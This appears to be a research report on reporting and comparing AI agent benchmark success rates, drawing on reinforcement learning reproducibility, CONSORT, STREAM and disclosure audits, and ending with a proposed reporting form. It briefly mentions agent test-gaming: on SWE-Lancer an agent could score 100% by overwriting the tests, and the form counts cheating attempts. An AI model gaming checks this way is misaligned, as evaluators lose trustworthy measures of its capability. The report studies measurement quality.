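Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that corrected errors in 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 others. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while the ranking stayed similar. Both original figures for o3 were therefore probably somewhat too low.

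The benchmark is now largely solved. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set in June 2026, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. The old dispute has recurred with another benchmark in the same announcement. OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold. This gap is more than twice as large as the one for o3, but readers could see both figures while the model was still new.

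### Lucky runs in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a program uses a neural network to learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each training run begins with a random seed, a number that determines its random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different programs.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the same algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016). A researcher who had called one group "our method" and the other "the previous method" could have published the difference as progress.

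They also compared three published software implementations of this algorithm. The three earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same task, with the same type and size of network.

Henderson and colleagues found these problems by rerunning known algorithms and reading how other researchers reported their results. Some researchers had published only the best of their runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

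Four years later, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that three to ten runs were still usual. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Researchers customarily compared algorithms by their median score over the games, and they would have needed 50 to 100 runs for a dependable comparison by that measure.

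A published ranking that placed an algorithm called CURL above an older one called DER was probably wrong. CURL's developers had used a scoring method that picks out maximum scores, while DER's score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's method to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published result. Taking the maximum of several varying scores inflates the result by chance. If scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten independent scores will be about 15 points above the average.

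Agarwal and colleagues recommended bootstrap confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all scores and averages the rest. This average has a much smaller margin of error than the median for the same number of runs. They also released rliable, a software library that does the calculations.

Some later researchers have followed this advice. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) also reports 95% intervals, but calculates them as 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of runs. With five runs, this makes the interval about 30% too narrow, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The paper describes using few seeds as still "common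 in practice".

A standard deviation is still the right choice for measuring how much individual runs vary. *GzDRL* (2026) uses one to show that five runs with the same seed coincide and five with different seeds spread out.

### Which remedies changed behaviour

Shared software has the best record of settling these disputes. Post modelled SacreBLEU on evalb, a program that scores how well other software analyses the grammar of English sentences. Evalb's settings file resolves details such as whether punctuation counts, and by Post's account the program gave researchers almost thirty years of comparable scores. They had little reason to avoid it, because using it was easier than writing their own. Shared software also made the MMLU dispute quick to settle, because one change to the Harness corrected the method for every model on the leaderboard.

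Shared software can lead everyone to make the same mistake. The Harness was already shared when it scored LLaMA-65B 15 points lower than the original program did. People noticed the error only because Meta had published a score that didn't come from the Harness, so occasional tests with different software are still useful.

In the years that Marie and colleagues studied, SacreBLEU did more to spread a standard method than to increase disclosure of settings. It prints a signature listing those settings automatically, but the author still has to copy it into the paper, and many didn't. The signature is valuable to a careful reader when it is included.

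Independent reruns informed the public more than they changed developers' behavior. Epoch AI's test corrected a misleading impression of o3 by providing a figure for the version people could use. OpenAI still announced a result with its own set-up on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Reruns also come late if the tester has to wait for the model's release, and someone has to pay for them.

Recommendations to report uncertainty were the easiest to ignore. Machine translation researchers had a suitable significance test from 2004, but the share of papers that used any such test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016, partly because researchers increasingly copied scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the older systems. This was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. The usual tests need the translations from both systems, which copied scores don't include.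 Readers of agent benchmarks have the same difficulty when a laboratory publishes a percentage without the result for each task.

Computing time was a bigger obstacle in reinforcement learning. Five runs on more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, so few groups could do the 50 or 100 runs that the median required. Agarwal and colleagues offered a method that works better with a handful of runs, along with code for it. This was much easier for researchers to adopt than a rule requiring more runs. The papers from 2025 and 2026 show that some researchers adopted the method, but a few examples can't establish how many.

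The remedies that worked best made the comparable method the easiest one to use. Agent developers can't fully copy this approach, because the scaffold is often part of the product they want to test. But laboratories with different scaffolds could still use the same program to calculate success rates from their saved attempts, and that program could automatically record the settings in the results file.

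## What reporting checklists changed in medicine and which exist for AI

Medical journals use a checklist instead of shared software. It lists the facts that every report of a randomized trial should contain. These trials assign patients to treatments by chance, and in the early 1990s many reports left out how the researchers had done this or how many patients they had later dropped. Two groups of researchers and editors wrote separate reporting standards, then merged them into CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which the journal JAMA published in 1996.

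Revisions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the 2025 revision, Hopewell and colleagues surveyed 317 people and then held a two-day meeting of 30 experts. The checklist now has 30 items, including a new section on open science that covers the trial's registration, protocol and data access.

### The CONSORT items that bear on success rates

Authors have to name the primary outcome (the main result they planned to measure) and define it in detail. The 2025 version lists the variable, the time of measurement and the "method of aggregation", such as a median or a proportion. In the invented grid of four tasks and five attempts, an agent's success rate is 45% or 75% depending on the method of aggregation.

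A flow diagram shows how many patients entered each group, how many received the treatment, how many dropped out and why, and how many the researchers analysed. A similar diagram for OpenAI's tacit knowledge test of GPT-6 Astra would show 60 questions, 16 refusals and 44 answers, of which 38 were correct. Readers could then see that the 63% score is 38 out of 60 and the 86% score is 38 out of 44.

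Each result also needs its own denominator, because researchers may have blood pressure readings for 200 patients but survival data for 240. The same problem arises in agent reports when a safety filter blocks some tasks for only one model.

For yes-or-no outcomes, authors report both the absolute and the relative effect. For example, GPT-5.5's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 17 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, or 2.9 times as high. Without the absolute difference, "nearly tripled" could describe a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

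Authors must also report harms in every group, including unexpected ones. An AI agent can delete a customer's files while failing a task, and a success rate counts that attempt as an ordinary failure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives a milder example from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Researchers who read the transcripts found that the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which the accuracy scores did not reveal.

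### Did reports improve?

A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It compared trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT with those in journals that did not, on 27 measures of completeness. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of the measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

This is weak evidence that CONSORT caused the improvement, since journals that endorse a checklist may have more careful editors anyway. Endorsement was also a weak intervention, because Turner and colleagues found that journals did not make clear to authors what it required.

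Reporting improved over the period. In 2017, Dechartres and colleagues examined 20,920 trials from Cochrane reviews. Among trials published between 1986 and 1990, 69% left it unclear how the researchers had generated the random sequence for assigning patients. Among those published between 2011 and 2014, about 15 years after the CONSORT checklist appeared, the share was still 31%. CONSORT probably contributed to the improvement, but trial registries and better training may have too.

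A trial at 46 journals, reported by Hopewell and colleagues in 2016, helps to explain why progress was slow. Some authors received a checklist tailored to their type of study, but among the 197 manuscripts analysed, their reports were not significantly more complete than the others.

Blanco and colleagues had more success in 2020 at the journal BMJ Open, which already required authors to submit a checklist. A researcher checked manuscripts against eight core CONSORT items and asked the authors to add each missing item. The revised manuscripts covered about 1.4 more of the eight items than manuscripts that went through ordinary peer review. The experiment included only 24 manuscripts, but it suggests that a checklist improves reporting more when someone other than the author checks it.

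### Outcomes dropped and added in leading journals

The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre, checked every new trial published in five leading journals over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT. The project compared the outcomes each trial reported with those listed in its registry entry or protocol.

Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones were correctly reported. The reports also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that were not identified as additions.

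The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and JAMA published none of the 31 letters they received between them. CONSORT already had an item on changes to outcomes, and the editors had a list of specific breaches, but they often did not act.

COMPare could find the discrepancies only because the researchers had registered their trials in advance. If a laboratory plans to report pass@1 but reports pass@12 after seeing the results, readers of the system card cannot detect the switch unless the laboratory had published its plan or given it to someone outside the company.

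### STREAM, for system cards

Medicine also has checklists for studies of AI. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers trials of treatments that involve AI, and its extra items include the algorithm's version and an analysis of errors. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a patient's condition or prognosis, and STARD-AI (2025) covers the accuracy of AI in diagnosis. None of them was designed for agents that attempt a benchmark's tasks several times.

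STREAM is the closest counterpart to CONSORT for system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it as *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. A grader gives each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing, and counts only information in the system card itself. Readers therefore should not have to assemble one result from three publications, as they must for UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5. McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

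Several criteria would settle questions raised earlier in this report. The card must give the number of tasks and, for full credit, the size of the original benchmark and how the developer chose any subset. It must also describe how agents can succeed and state which version of the model the developer tested and, for full credit, the limits on tokens or time.

Three parts of STREAM bear directly on how a rate combines several attempts:

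- **Representative statistics.** The developer presents the "most appropriate" summary, usually a mean, a maximum or both, and justifies the choice for full credit.
- **Uncertainty.** The developer gives a confidence interval or a similar measure, with its confidence level.
- **Number of runs.** Full credit requires the number of runs behind the statistics, but a footnote waives this for some results, such as "best-of-N", because the name implies it.

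Letting laboratories choose which statistic to report is sensible, since different readers need different figures. But two laboratories can then both earn full credit and still publish rates that cannot be compared.

The waiver is harder to defend. Like OpenAI's "pass@4" on SRE-Bench, "best-of-5" could refer to single questions or to whole runs.

These differences are easily lost, even in STREAM's own sample answers. One sample table lists an invented model at 52.6% with extra scaffolding, averaged over five runs, and at 63.7% with the same scaffolding, more computing resources and best-of-5 sampling. Readers can't tell how much of the 11-point gain comes from the resources and how much from counting the best answer. In another sample answer, the model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The interval extends about 1.96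 × 8.2/√10 points on either side of the average, so it covers only the variation between runs. An interval for performance on similar questions would be wider, but a developer could follow this example exactly and never mention the difference.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist and the NIST draft

Zhu and colleagues wrote their Agentic Benchmark Checklist mainly for benchmark developers. Its items cover whether tasks are solvable, whether graders detect success, and how developers report a benchmark's weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and none met all 13 reporting items.

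Their detailed assessments show which reporting items developers neglect most. All ten benchmarks were at least partly open to the public, and six reported results for people or another non-AI baseline. But only MLE-bench reported confidence intervals or another measure of statistical significance, and only GAIA, a test of general assistants, included a trivial agent for comparison. Running such an agent takes little effort and can reveal broken graders. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests.

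The checklist also includes an item on estimating how much known flaws affect the score. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with BIRD, where agents turn questions into database queries and an estimated 11.65% of the reference answers are wrong. If the same share e of passes and of failures is wrong, an agent with a measured success rate s has a true rate of s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e, so a measured 70% on BIRD becomes about 65%. That assumption is doubtful because a wrong reference answer is probably more likely to get a correct query marked wrong than an incorrect one marked right, so the true rate could well be above 70%.

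In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2 and took comments until the end of March. AI 800-2 is a companion to NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 and offers voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It applies to agents as well as language models.

According to Princeton University's comment, the draft lets evaluators choose the number of trials per task by weighing cost against uncertainty, suggests they consider publishing results for each task, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025, which they could not have seen with a single run per task.

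| What readers need to know | CONSORT 2025 | STREAM | Agentic Benchmark Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks or patients left out | Numbers and reasons | Number, and how the developer chose the subset | No item |
| Definition of success | Yes | Yes | Checks that the grader is sound |
| Attempts per task | Not relevant to most trials | Number of runs, with an exception for best-of-N | No item |
| How attempts combine into one rate | Method of aggregation | Developer's choice, with a reason | No item |
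| Refusals and interruptions | Losses, with reasons | Refusals, if they affected the result | Stop the test if an outside service fails |
| Margin of error | Yes | Yes, of any suitable kind | Yes, of any suitable kind |
| Result for each task | Statement on data sharing | No item | No item |

The row on combining attempts matters most for comparing agents, and neither AI checklist prescribes a common rule. Readers know exactly what GPT-5.5's 93.33% on OpenAI's cyber range means, because OpenAI gives the number of scenarios, the number of trials and the rule for passing. The result would still fall short of STREAM's standard because it has no margin of error. UK AISI's result of 90.5% ± 12.9 points has a margin, but it would also fall short because OpenAI's card gives neither the confidence level nor the number of tasks.

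### Audits of what developers disclose

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three system cards from spring 2025 against 23 STREAM criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one card for at least one test, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any card. These counts take the best result across all cards and tests, and the reporting on individual tests scored much worse.

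| Developer's report | Criteria at least partly met, on its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three companies used the same virology test. Google's card was the only one with labelled confidence intervals for it, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two included. Each company could have improved its card by adopting what its competitors already did, without inventing a new method.

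The format OpenAI chose for the virology test made o3 look no better than the older o1. Both scored 59% in OpenAI's card, where OpenAI stated that the model had to pick one correct answer. When the test's developers ran the harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The harder version became the recommended one only after the card came out, so OpenAI broke no rule by using the easier one. But readers would have been less likely to misread the tie if OpenAI had warned in the card that the easier version might hide progress.

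These grades are limited because all three graders had helped to write STREAM, the companies published their cards before it existed, and those companies were among the most open at the time. Reed and colleagues did send their assessments to the companies for correction. Reporting varied more across the industry as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "no quantitative results" for the cyberattack tests in the card for one of Meta's Llama models.

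In May 2026, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi published an audit of the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for language models alone. They graded each paper, together with its public code, on five subjects: the benchmark's version and subset, the scaffold, the model's settings, the cost and the causes of failure. The average score was 0.38 out of 1 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the others.

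None of the eight agent papers reported how many tokens, how much money or how much time it took to run the model. None fully identified the software environment either, usually because they named a package whose contents could later change under the same name. AgentBench had the highest score of the eight, 0.70, partly because it counted five kinds of outcome in each environment. SWE-bench scored 0.20, but its paper predates most of the scaffolds that people now use with it.

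A single auditor graded each paper once, and several grades were close calls, so small differences between benchmarks mean little. The audit covers only the original papers, not the many later reports of results on the same benchmarks. Its most useful finding is that every zero came from an omission rather than a false statement. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that software should record the settings automatically, and provide patches of about 30 lines each that make two existing scaffolds do this.

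Their sample settings file records the number of passes per task and a headline figure called "resolved", but it still has no entry for how the passes were combined. For the invented grid, the file could show five passes and either 0.75 or 0.45, and a reader would have to guess which rule produced the figure.

### Ticking boxes without substance

Critics of checklists can point to COMPare, which found that papers in journals that endorsed CONSORT still misreported their outcomes. An AI developer could likewise write "we report the maximum because it is the most relevant statistic" and receive full credit on that criterion.

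McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for specific facts. For example, a grader can check whether the card states who wrote a test's answers and whether anyone reviewed them independently, rather than answer a vague question about how the developer built the test. Five people also tried a late draft on two system cards, and the team clarified the wording that confused them. Specific questions make empty answers easier to spot, but STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a flawed evaluation can get a perfect score if the developer describes it fully.

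Registering plans in advance is a stronger protection. Under STREAM, developers should report which results would have changed their conclusion about the model's risk, and whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside body. None of the three cards from spring 2025 gave such concrete conditions. If developers also registered their counting rule, an outsider could check system cards against what was registered, as COMPare did with trial reports.

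### Nobody can refuse a system card

A medical journal can reject a paper that lacks a flow diagram, whereas an AI company publishes its system card on its own website, where no journal editor can reject it. The medical evidence suggests that this difference matters less than it appears to, because journals had the power to refuse incomplete reports for decades and seldom used it fully. At BMJ Open, it helped to have a person read the manuscript and ask for the missing facts. Outside graders can do the same for a system card, although they can't make the company reply.

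Leaderboard maintainers control where results appear, so they could require a settings file with every entry and show readers which parts are missing, as Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of results, already gives a verified mark to organizations that submit data through their own accounts, and its maintainers ask contributors to document the details of each run. Outside testers can also publish separately from developers, as SecureBio has done with its reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5.

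California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds some legal pressure. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It also bars materially false or misleading statements about such risks. But it does not prescribe how to calculate a result, so a company could comply by reporting pass@1, pass@12 or a written summary without a percentage.

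The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to comply. Those that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets at most a summary, so regulators may be able to find out how a company counted success when readers of its system card can't.

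### Details that are dangerous to publish

A full description of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a list of prompts that got past a model's refusals could help people misuse the model. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their scaffolds secret.

STREAM allows for this through third-party attestation. The developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, instead of putting them in the card. That body confirms in the card that it has seen them, and graders then treat the criterion as met. For sample questions, removing the dangerous parts may be enough. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends including one example question per benchmark, with details such as the name of the virus removed. California's law also allows companies to black out passages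 to protect security or trade secrets, but they must say what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

Attestation works well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer made a serious effort to get the model's best performance. It is a poor substitute for numbers, because a reader can't recalculate a success rate from a statement that someone else has checked it. The attesting body also needs enough time and independence to object.

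Most of the facts needed to interpret a success rate are not dangerous to publish. For each scenario on its cyber range, OpenAI could publish the number of successes in 16 trials without describing any attacks. An attacker might learn from the counts which operations the model is good at, but could already learn much of that from the published list of passes and failures.

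## A reporting form for success rates and a procedure for comparing two figures

The facts behind a success rate fit on one page. The eight-item form below combines the steps from the earlier sections with ideas from CONSORT and STREAM. It is a new proposal that no laboratory uses yet. The sample entries describe an invented benchmark of 40 tasks, which repeats the results in each row of the original four-task grid for ten tasks.

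| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand, in one sentence | The chance that model M, in scaffold S, retrieves the hidden string in one attempt at a task like those in benchmark B |
| Benchmark version and task list | Version 1.2 with its standard grader, all 40 tasks, identifiers attached |
| Agent and budget | Model released on 3 September, scaffold version 2.0, command line, no internet, two million total tokens per attempt |
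| Attempts per task | 5 |
| Refusals and failures | 6 refusals and 9 timeouts counted as failures, 3 crashes rerun, no successful cheating found |
| Primary metric, with interval | 45% per attempt, 95% interval for similar tasks 33% to 57% |
| Per-attempt rate beside any pass@k | pass@1 45%, pass@5 75% |
| Successes and attempts per task | Attached: ten tasks each with 5, 3, 1 and 0 successes in 5 attempts |

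For a headline or chart, one line is enough: "45% per attempt, 75% at least once in 5 (40 tasks, benchmark B 1.2, 2M tokens)". A journalist with room for only one percentage should keep its label, "per attempt" or "at least once in 5".

### GPT-6 Astra's CyScenarioBench result on the form

OpenAI reports both an average success rate and a count of challenges solved from Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench. That is more than many reports include, but it would still leave most of the form blank.

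| Item | What OpenAI reports | What a reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | "Average success rate" on long hacking operations | Whether partial solutions earn credit |
| Version and task list | 10 challenges, no version or names | Whether they were among the 11 used for GPT-5.5 |
| Agent and budget | Model name, no public internet access | Whether another developer's model had the same scaffold and limits |
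| Attempts per task | Not disclosed | How many tries it took to solve 9 of 10 |
| Refusals and failures | Not disclosed | Whether the model failed or declined to try |
| Primary metric, with interval | 59%, no interval | How far the result might differ on similar challenges |
| Per-attempt rate beside any pass@k | 59% beside 9 of 10 solved | Nothing, apart from the missing k |
| Successes and attempts per task | Not disclosed | Any other pass@k, and a task-by-task comparison |

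The 59% average implies that Irregular made at least seven attempts at each of the ten challenges, assuming every challenge got the same number of attempts and partial solutions earned no credit. Fewer attempts can't produce an average that rounds to 59%. Five attempts each, for example, could give 58% or 60%, but nothing in between.

The width of the interval depends on the missing results for each challenge. If the agent had about the same success rate on all nine challenges it solved, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of about 13 points for similar challenges. If it nearly always succeeded on some and almost never on others, the margin could be as large as 32 points. A 20-point lead over a fixed score would be convincing in the first case but weak in the second.

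GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of 10 challenges. The results for each challenge would also show whether GPT-6 Astra solved those six and three others, or five of them and the four that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't solve.

The missing budget matters most for comparisons between developers. Irregular estimated that, across all its benchmarks, a success with GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol. That ratio helps a buyer choose between the two, but it doesn't show how many tokens either model was allowed to use.

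### Which file formats keep each attempt

If a laboratory publishes its form only as a PDF, someone has to retype the numbers before recalculating anything. A machine-readable file with a separate entry for each attempt avoids this.

Inspect logs meet this condition. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, each attempt has its own record with a task identifier and an attempt number. The record also gives the score, any error, the limit that ended the attempt, and the token limit in force, including which kinds of token counted toward it. For the whole run, the log lists the task identifiers, the rule for combining attempts, and the number of attempts with no score. A short program can rebuild the full grid from these records.

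When someone edits a score in Inspect, the log also keeps the original value and can store the editor's name and reason, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Evaluators should turn on the option that logs refusals as warnings, because it is off by default.

The report has to state how the evaluator treated failed attempts, because the software allows more than one treatment. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists one command that excludes attempts from a finished run's metrics and another that scores them as empty attempts. The choice can change the success rate by several points, as with the crashes on task C in the original grid.

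*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for results from many sources, including Inspect. Each run has a main record and an optional second file with details of each test item. By May 2026 the project's public database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

The second file has fields for the task, the conversation, the score, token use and errors such as refusals, but no standard field for the attempt number. The converter for Inspect logs keeps that number, but it uses scores that Inspect has already combined across attempts when they are available. For a task with three successes in five attempts, all five entries could therefore contain 0.6, or 1 if one success was enough to pass. A laboratory can avoid the problem by submitting each repetition of the benchmark as a separate run, since every run gets its own identifier.

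A common format also can't supply facts that nobody published. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records so that they can include older results. With their 31 source formats weighted equally, only 23% of results included the temperature and 27% included the platform that ran the model.

The settings file that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose is most useful for identifying the agent. It covers the scaffold version, tools, step limit, run date and exact software environment, and counts failures by cause. But it has only one headline result and no entries for individual tasks or attempts. Their checking program finds missing entries and wrong data types but would miss implausible values, such as a temperature of 999.

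OpenEval organizes its database by test item and includes each item's content and the responses to it, so this format suits public benchmarks better than secret ones.

A laboratory can practically combine the two by keeping its Inspect logs internally and publishing a small file with four columns: task code, attempt number, result and reason for any interruption. If its tasks are secret, it should not publish the logs' own summaries, because these summaries include the task text and the target answer. It can attach the small file to an Every Eval Ever record. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes how to display a score on a model's public page with a link back to the full record.

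### What to release when the tasks are secret

Stable code numbers can replace task names within one laboratory's reports. Two laboratories that hold the same task can independently produce the same code by hashing its text, which converts it into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse. Every Eval Ever hashes the question and the reference answer together. Hashing is less safe for short or predictable tasks, because anyone who guesses the text can check the guess against the code.

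These codes can also expose a false match, in which two runs have the same benchmark name and settings but use different items. When Batzner and colleagues reran the Entity-Matching test with the same recipe as the official run, the two sets of results had no items in common, because a change in the order of the data had altered which items the software selected.

If results for single tasks would reveal too much, the laboratory can publish counts by category or difficulty tier. For Sandbox Bench, OpenAI withheld the names of the affected software because all but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days, which attackers could use before a fix was available. It did publish the number of targets solved in each category. Readers could also calculate pass@k if the report gave the number of attempts per target and how many targets were solved zero times, once, twice and so on.

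The third option is to give the full grid to an outside body, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for other sensitive details. To support a comparison, that body has to do more than confirm it has seen the results. For example, it could calculate one laboratory's success rate under another's rule. If two laboratories both gave it their grids, it could publish the difference on their shared tasks, with an interval, without revealing the tasks.

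### Checking whether two figures are comparable

A reader with two success rates should make four checks, in this order:

| Check | Question | What to do about a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Do both figures use the same definition of success, and does it fit the reader's question? | Recalculate from the counts of refusals, crashes and cheating, or stop |
| Tasks | Did both agents attempt the same versions of the same tasks? | Use only the shared tasks, or calculate bounds |
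| Agent and budget | Do the agents differ only in the part the reader wants to compare? | Find results with a common set-up, or stop |
| Metric | Are both figures per attempt, or for the same k? | Recalculate from the counts, or calculate bounds |

The weakest result from the four checks determines whether the pair is directly comparable, comparable after recomputation, comparable only through bounds, or not comparable. When a report omits one of the facts, the reader has to assume it and should state the assumption beside the comparison.

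OpenAI's SRE-Bench results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are directly comparable because both use the same 262 program files and the same rule for combining four trials. The ambiguity of OpenAI's "pass@4" therefore doesn't affect the comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% (260 files) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.7% (180 files). GPT-6 Astra also used about a quarter as many output tokens, so extra computing doesn't explain its lead. The 262 files come from only 19 original programs, so the result is weaker evidence about other software than a result on 262 unrelated programs would be.

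As an example of two figures that need recomputation, suppose one laboratory reports that agent P "solved 75%" of the invented 40-task benchmark. Another reports a "62.5% success rate" for agent Q on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and budget, and both laboratories publish their counts. Agent P had five attempts per task, and its results are those in the sample form. Agent Q had two attempts per task and succeeded twice on 20 tasks, once on ten and never on the other ten.

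| | Published figure | pass@1 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 75% | 45% | 57.5% |
| Agent Q | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% |

Agent P's published figure is higher, but agent Q is 17.5 points ahead on both measures that the two grids have in common. Readers can't calculate pass@5 for agent Q, because it had only two attempts at each task.

Two CyScenarioBench averages over different numbers of challenges can be compared only through bounds. Anthropic's Mythos 5 averaged 47.0% over nine challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% over ten. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates on the ten challenges add up to about 2.7. If the nine are among the ten, the extra challenge contributed between 0 and 1 to that sum, so GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between about 19% and 30% on the other nine, well below Mythos 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 24.4%, which falls within that range, so it is unknown whether Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6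 Sol did better. Both conclusions assume that the testers used similar scaffolds and budgets.

The figures in the last pair don't show which model is better, because both the model and the scaffold differ. On the research-reproduction benchmark CORE-Bench Hard, Batzner and colleagues list 42.2% for both Claude Opus 4.1 in the Claude Code scaffold and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 in the CORE-Agent scaffold. The results for the other two combinations of model and scaffold show how misleading this tie is.

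| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |

The newer model leads by 36 points in one scaffold and trails by 9 in the other. But a buyer choosing between the two original agents as complete products could compare them directly. The agents performed equally well, but the run with Opus 4.5 cost $169, about half the $332 for the Opus 4.1 run.

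### What the form costs, and which five items to keep

The evaluator can fill in most of the form without running extra attempts, because they already have the information. The form sets no minimum number of attempts, so a laboratory that ran each task once can still complete it honestly.

Repeated attempts are the main expense in measuring a more precise rate or a pass@k. In the results that Batzner and colleagues list, one run of CORE-Bench Hard cost between $68 and $412, depending on the agent. Making five attempts per task instead of one would add about $270 to $1,650. A large developer could easily afford this for one new model, but a university group testing all six of the listed agents would pay almost $4,600 more.

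Published results also save others from repeating the tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their database with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000, excluding the extra expense of running agents.

Software can fill in most of the settings. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect each further result to take almost no extra work once a team has added the recording code to its scaffold. People still have to read transcripts to identify crashes and cheating. Reading all 200 transcripts from 40 tasks with five attempts each would take about 33 hours at ten minutes per transcript. Reading only the 90 successes and a random 20 of the failures would take about 18 hours. A company may also need a security specialist to check what it can safely publish.

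A laboratory that can report only five items should choose facts that readers can't work out for themselves:

1. successes and attempts for each task, with stable task codes;
2. the definition of success, with the number of refusals, crashes and cheating attempts;
3. the versions of the benchmark and grader;
4. the model version and scaffold;
5. the budget for each attempt.

The list leaves out the per-attempt rate, its interval and pass@k because readers can calculate them from the first item. If the results for each task have to stay secret, the best substitute is the number of tasks with each success count.
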